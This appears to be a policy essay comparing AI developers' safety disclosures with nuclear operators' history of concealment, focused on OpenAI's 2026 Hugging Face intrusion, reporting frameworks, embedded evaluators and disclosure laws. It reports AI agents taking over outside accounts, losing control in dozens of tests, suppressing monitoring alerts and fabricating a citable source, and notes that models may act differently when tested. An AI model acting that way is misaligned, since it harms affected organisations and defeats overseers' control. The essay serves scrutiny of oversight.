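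OpenAI confirmed the "wiki incident" on 5 September, after Reuters had published the story. OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

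Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to be discussed in publications such as system cards, while an intrusion that affected security, such as the one at Hugging Face, had led to immediate notification.

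This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had described other agents using the internet in unintended ways. But the category was also convenient for OpenAI, because a system card can describe a type of behaviour without naming the website where it happened, so the people who run that website learn nothing from it. TEPCO's engineers faced a similar problem of judgement when they decided which cracks were important enough to report. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed offered little guidance because the incident did not fit its reporting categories cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

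### What outside investigators added

OpenAI released its 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outside scrutiny so soon, which few of the nuclear operators who hid accidents did.

OpenAI also asked the outsiders, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period covered the attack, and the narrow scope probably helped them finish within weeks. But it excluded May and June, when OpenAI's staff had missed or misunderstood the warning signs, so the public depended more heavily on the company for an account of those months.

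Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers said in a Reuters report that this seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. The two sides may disagree mainly about how much detail counts as disclosure. There was no evidence that this earlier activity had led to a breach.

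Reuters also noted that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them. Wiedermann-Moeller could investigate because the agents had left traces on systems outside OpenAI's control. He could not have investigated a failed test inside the company.

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Postponing the release was cautious and presumably expensive. But developers usually report test results when they release a model, so if they cancel a release, the public may not get a system card for the model that did badly.

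### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, along with the six reports that included the 27 altered summaries. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company described the cases as observations from the previous six months. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

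OpenAI discovered one of the six cases on 9 August, one on 9 July and at least two on 25 May, and published them between five and sixteen weeks later. In one of the May cases, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be an incident that The Indian Express dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and nearly four more to publish it.

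Under the new framework, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs larger investigation, for example because other organisations are involved | No fixed date |

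The Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the reporting track that has no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Flexibility is reasonable because complex cases take longer to understand, and publishing a security hole before its owner has repaired it helps attackers. But the deadlines are firmest for the cases that matter least to outsiders. A better rule might set a short deadline for privately telling the people affected and leave more time for the public report.

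OpenAI did not include the Medicare breach among the six cases, although it had emailed Services Australia six days before publishing them. Readers could not have told from the six reports that OpenAI also knew of a breach at a foreign government's website. The omission does not prove that the company selected only harmless cases, since Services Australia was still investigating.

### Studies of missing, late and selective reports

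Researchers had found gaps in developers' reporting before these incidents. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan and colleagues scored companies on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, risks and model monitoring. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of the drop may be because the researchers revised their criteria and added companies they had not scored before.

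*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in 2026, covers 30 widely used AI agents. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no results of internal safety tests, and for 23 they had provided no information about third-party testing. As in Dye's model of disclosure, an outsider cannot tell whether a given developer has kept test results private or has none to disclose.

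Other reports came out after the public had started using the model. On 25 March 2025, Google made available a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it regarded as experimental. It published the model's first model card, a shorter kind of system card, on 16 April. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

A report published on time may still not support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers often list test results without explaining why those results show that a model is safe. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of biology problems, readers need to know whether the company would have worried at 50 per cent or at 90. They also need to know whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's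 abilities. The criticism applies even to honest companies, which can publish accurate numbers and still be too quick to conclude from them that a model is safe.

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns performance rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined a popular website that ranks models by users' votes. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that developers could choose which scores to make public. The people who ran the website disputed parts of the paper. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about two standard deviations above the average. Chubu's engineers exploited the same statistical effect with their earthquake waves, and a developer could exploit it in safety tests too.

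### What employees may say

Until 2024, according to a Vox report that May, departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and not to mention the promise, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. The threat could still have kept former employees quiet, especially those whose shares were worth a great deal. Former employees were important informants in the nuclear cases.

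OpenAI dropped these terms after the report and released most former employees from them. California has since given some AI company staff legal protection when they report serious dangers. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety among the concerns employees can raise and treats retaliation as misconduct. It asks staff to report problems even if they are unsure whether the policy covers them.

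Under the policy, contractors are supposed to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The employer then decides whether OpenAI needs to know. This arrangement is common, but the employer may hesitate to bring bad news to an important customer.

Being allowed to raise a concern also does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report of 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the report's opening paragraphs. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The newspaper had seen messages from the exchange,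 but the claim that no further security measures followed came from the employees, who were unnamed and spoke to reporters without authorisation.

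## How far the nuclear record applies to AI developers' safety reports

The nuclear record supports distrust of AI developers' safety reports only if four things are true of the developers as well:

1. They hold most of the evidence about their models' safety.
2. Bad findings cost them time, money or standing.
3. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a finding exists.
4. Outsiders seldom discover concealment, or discover it late.

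If so, a developer's assurance that a model is safe deserves limited trust until someone else can check it. This holds even if no developer is lying, because an honest report and a selective one can look identical to outsiders, as they did at Hamaoka, so readers have to discount both.

### Who holds the evidence

Anyone, including a competitor, can buy access to a released AI model and test it, which nobody could do with a reactor. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and quotes Anthropic's view that no single team could think of every useful test. Other Japanese utilities had no comparable way to examine TEPCO's core shrouds.

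Developers hold far more of the evidence about models they have not released. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that studies whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because those problems arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how well a company monitors its models and how its staff respond to alarms, which customers cannot see.

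In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It also says it cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons for secrecy, but a developer can also use them to hide unflattering facts, and an outsider cannot easily tell when that is happening.

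Outsiders may even struggle to find out who noticed an incident first. OpenAI publicly reported that its own monitoring raised an alarm about the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The two accounts may refer to different people or different stages of the discovery, but only OpenAI's internal records could settle the question.

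### What a bad finding costs a developer

An AI developer that reports a dangerous model may have to delay its release while competitors release theirs, just as a nuclear operator that reports a crack may lose weeks of electricity sales. The developer may also be sued. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

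California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day to review its records. But the court could count violations very differently, and the claim on profits could be worth far more.

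The lawsuit may also make other developers less candid. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that publishing less is safer.

Developers do have one motive for disclosure that nuclear operators lacked. A report that a model can break into computers also advertises its abilities, which may attract customers and investors or help persuade governments to adopt rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Reporting a crack did not help a utility sell electricity. A developer may therefore exaggerate some dangers, especially those that come from a model's skill. It gains much less from admitting that its monitoring failed or that it took weeks to warn a government about a breach.

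### Whether outsiders can tell what is missing

The California lawsuit may be an example of the silence Dye described, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a company has bad news. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are comparable, readers of OpenAI's public reports knew about at most a third of the incidents and could not estimate how many others there were.

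They may not be comparable, because the state could be using a broader definition and OpenAI may have been preparing some cases for publication. Investigators say they still know little about the incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to their subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" with blog posts and redacted letters, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

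AI developers also have no agreed definition of a defect like the one the American code gives for reactor cracks. They mostly write their own thresholds, and one company may treat an event as a research observation while another treats the same kind of event as a security incident. A developer can therefore leave something out of its reports without breaking a clear rule.

The result of a test also depends heavily on how testers run it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. A tester who allows 50 independent attempts has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success. Both could report their results accurately, but a reader who saw only the first report would probably think the model much safer than a reader who saw only the second. Unlike steel, a model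 may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

A developer could choose the prompts, number of attempts or model version that give a favourable result, much as Chubu's engineers chose earthquake waves. A tester who gives up early can produce the same misleading result in good faith.

### How often concealment comes to light

Some AI incidents have surfaced within weeks or months, much faster than most of the nuclear cases. Agents that enter other people's computers leave traces there, like the fallout that reached Forsmark, and independent researchers have found several. A model that fails an internal test or disables a monitor leaves no comparable trace outside the company. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this themselves.

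AI companies may be more exposed to whistleblowers than nuclear operators were, because their researchers change employers often and can usually find other work. But in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed the two men's account (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed them, staff who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less.

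Competition is also an imperfect protection against concealment. AI developers gain from exposing a rival's failures, whereas Japanese utilities had less reason to expose each other because they served separate regions and shared a reputation. But if several developers have had similar incidents, each may, like the Japanese operators with cracked shrouds, hesitate to provoke an investigation of the whole industry.

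### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics of nuclear analogies are arguing against a different proposal, an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), by Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, responded to calls for such an agency. AI models would be much harder to account for than nuclear material, because inspectors can weigh uranium but anyone can copy software. This is a serious problem for AI safeguards inspections, but it matters less when comparing organisations that report on their own safety.

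In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to come slowly enough for institutions to adapt. If they are right, a misleading safety report will usually do less harm than a hidden reactor defect, and society can spend less on checking such reports, although the reports would be no more reliable.

A stronger objection is that the nuclear cases are all known failures, so they provide no rate of concealment that anyone could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. AI developers have also voluntarily disclosed more in a few months of 2026 than many nuclear operators did in years.

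The comparison is therefore a reason to be cautious about what developers leave out, but not to presume that they are lying. It applies best to unreleased models and internal safeguards, and least well to the abilities of released models.

### Admissions and reassurances

Readers should give a developer's admissions more weight than its reassurances. In an invented example, outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a serious flaw. The developer's tests detect 80 per cent of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. The developer publishes some share h of the flaws it detects and otherwise issues a reassuring report. After a reassuring report, the chance that the model has a flaw is

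0.2 × (1 − 0.8h) / (1 − 0.16h).

| Share of detected flaws the developer publishes | Chance of a flaw after a reassuring report | Chance of a flaw after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Half | 13 per cent | 100 per cent |
| None | 20 per cent | No admissions |

A reassuring report cuts the estimated risk by three quarters if the developer is fully candid, but leaves it unchanged if the developer publishes nothing bad. An admission is equally informative in the first two rows, because in this example only developers of flawed models make one.

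A developer's admission of a flaw is weaker evidence if developers sometimes exaggerate. If developers of sound models falsely announced a dangerous flaw 5 per cent of the time, and developers of flawed models published half of the flaws they detected, only two in three announcements would be true. A developer's claim that its model is alarmingly powerful therefore deserves more scepticism than an admission that it missed an attack.

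The number of admitted incidents is usually only a minimum for the true number. Candour about one subject also does not guarantee candour about another, as the Soviet presentation in Vienna showed.

### Grading self-reports by who else can check them

The more easily another party can reproduce a finding, the less its credibility depends on the developer's honesty.

| What the developer reports | Who else can check it | How much weight it deserves |
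|---|---|---|
| Test results for a released model, with the method | Customers, rivals and researchers | A lot, once someone has repeated the test |
| A breach of another organisation's system | That organisation, if it kept its logs | A lot for the breach itself, less for its cause |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Evaluators with access to it | Moderate if they can publish freely, otherwise little |
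| How well internal monitoring works | Staff and evaluators with access to the records | Little without their confirmation |
| A total number of incidents | Nobody outside, unless a court or regulator obtains the records | Treat it as a minimum |
| No known incidents | Usually nobody | Very little, unless the developer explains how it searched |

A developer can improve the grade of its own report. If, before testing starts, it publishes how many attempts it will make and which versions it will test, readers can notice when a result is missing. When it reports finding no problem, it can also describe how it searched. Anthropic's review of its test runs, for example, was more informative than a bare statement that it knew of no breaches would have been.

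Even results for released models need careful interpretation, because a company may change a model after testing it or test it without the safeguards that customers encounter. A rival that gets a different result can at least ask for an explanation, though the difference alone doesn't prove that the company lied.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer and can examine its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

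Anthropic began giving this access to METR in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

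Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. This differs considerably from the terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which developers shared internal models and information but had to approve any non-public facts METR disclosed.

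Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture, a consulting company, for its work as an evaluator. The two have run a joint business group since 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable report than METR does.

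Anthropic compares its programme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The NRC's resident inspectors are another comparison, but both they and bank examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, whereas METR has access by agreement with Anthropic.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

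OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

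Transluce agrees that its access is not like an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can examine records of earlier tests and a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, and it takes no payment for the work.

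Transluce controls its own report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce's full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, a private letter to the operator's board worked only after years of ignored criticism.

Apollo's terms restrict it in a different way. It will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to test four of the company's safety claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. Testing specific claims is useful because evidence can refute them. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,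 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators may ask to speak to additional staff. But OpenAI might still learn who had raised a concern, as TEPCO did in 2000. The researcher Sydney Von Arx also pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

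METR will have more freedom when it examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but its review won't cover problems in other runs.

Goodfire's project looks less like independent oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, though he welcomes the help and calls all four evaluators good choices. He thinks the programme deserves credit even though it falls short of Altman's pledge.

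OpenAI's new terms for outside evaluators are more generous than some of its old ones. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company said it reviewed and approved evaluators' publications, and its contracts treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control but still cannot publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

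Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Even a diligent team of six will miss much of what a large AI company does, just as inspectors miss much of what happens at a nuclear plant.

### Reporting laws, whistleblower rules and audits

Developers could in principle withdraw from these voluntary arrangements. Governments have also begun to impose legal duties, with the following status in December 2026:

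| Measure | Legal status | What it provides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports, published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, published safety frameworks | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
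| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible for makers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents, documents and model access on official request | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Applies from 2028 | Audits of developers | Not yet applicable |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators | None |

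Incident reporting rules are meant to prevent delays like those at Shika and Kori. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so the first ground might not have required OpenAI to report it, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the second applied.

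Reporting duties also depend on managers' willingness to declare incidents, and outside scrutiny seemed to make managers at French nuclear plants more willing. California's law should help because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can punish falsification. The law will be harder to apply to a report that is accurate but incomplete.

California's special whistleblower protections apply to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. Someone who worked for a contractor, as the informant in the TEPCO case had, might have to rely on other laws. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

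Audits could reveal selective reporting if the auditors see discarded results as well as published ones. Illinois's auditors will need to inspect the original test records and choose what to examine, unlike the lawyers who reviewed TEPCO's leak tests mostly from reports.

The White House accord has no penalties, but it may influence developers. OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A public promise makes backing out embarrassing, but it does not give officials the right to see a model or question an engineer.

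### What a foreign government can check

A government whose citizens use an American AI model cannot detect a failed safety test in California the way Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout. It usually depends on the developer to report the problem, or on American officials to pass on what they know. Those officials may know little, and may not want to damage an important industry. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

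The government's agencies can gather some evidence themselves by keeping detailed server logs and searching them for the methods agents used in known breaches. They can then share the results with other countries. Services Australia might have found the Medicare breach this way, since the intruding agent had used its portal. But logs record only what reaches a country's own systems, and they often reveal a breach after the damage is done.

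A government can also test released models, in its own laboratories or with other countries. OpenAI already works with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Government testers can choose their own methods and decide how many attempts to allow. To test models before release, however, they need the developer's permission or a legal right to access.

Governments with large markets can obtain such rights more easily than those with small ones. The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and the Commission can demand information and access to a model. A smaller country could join with others or attach conditions to government contracts. It could require developers to notify a named security office, rather than an address for public tips, within a day of suspecting a breach, and to preserve the relevant records for its investigators.

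An Australian official who reads Transluce's public report will learn nothing directly about unreleased models like those that entered the Medicare portal. Embedded evaluators could give foreign governments evidence about internal models if those governments could nominate some of the evaluators or receive their unredacted reports.
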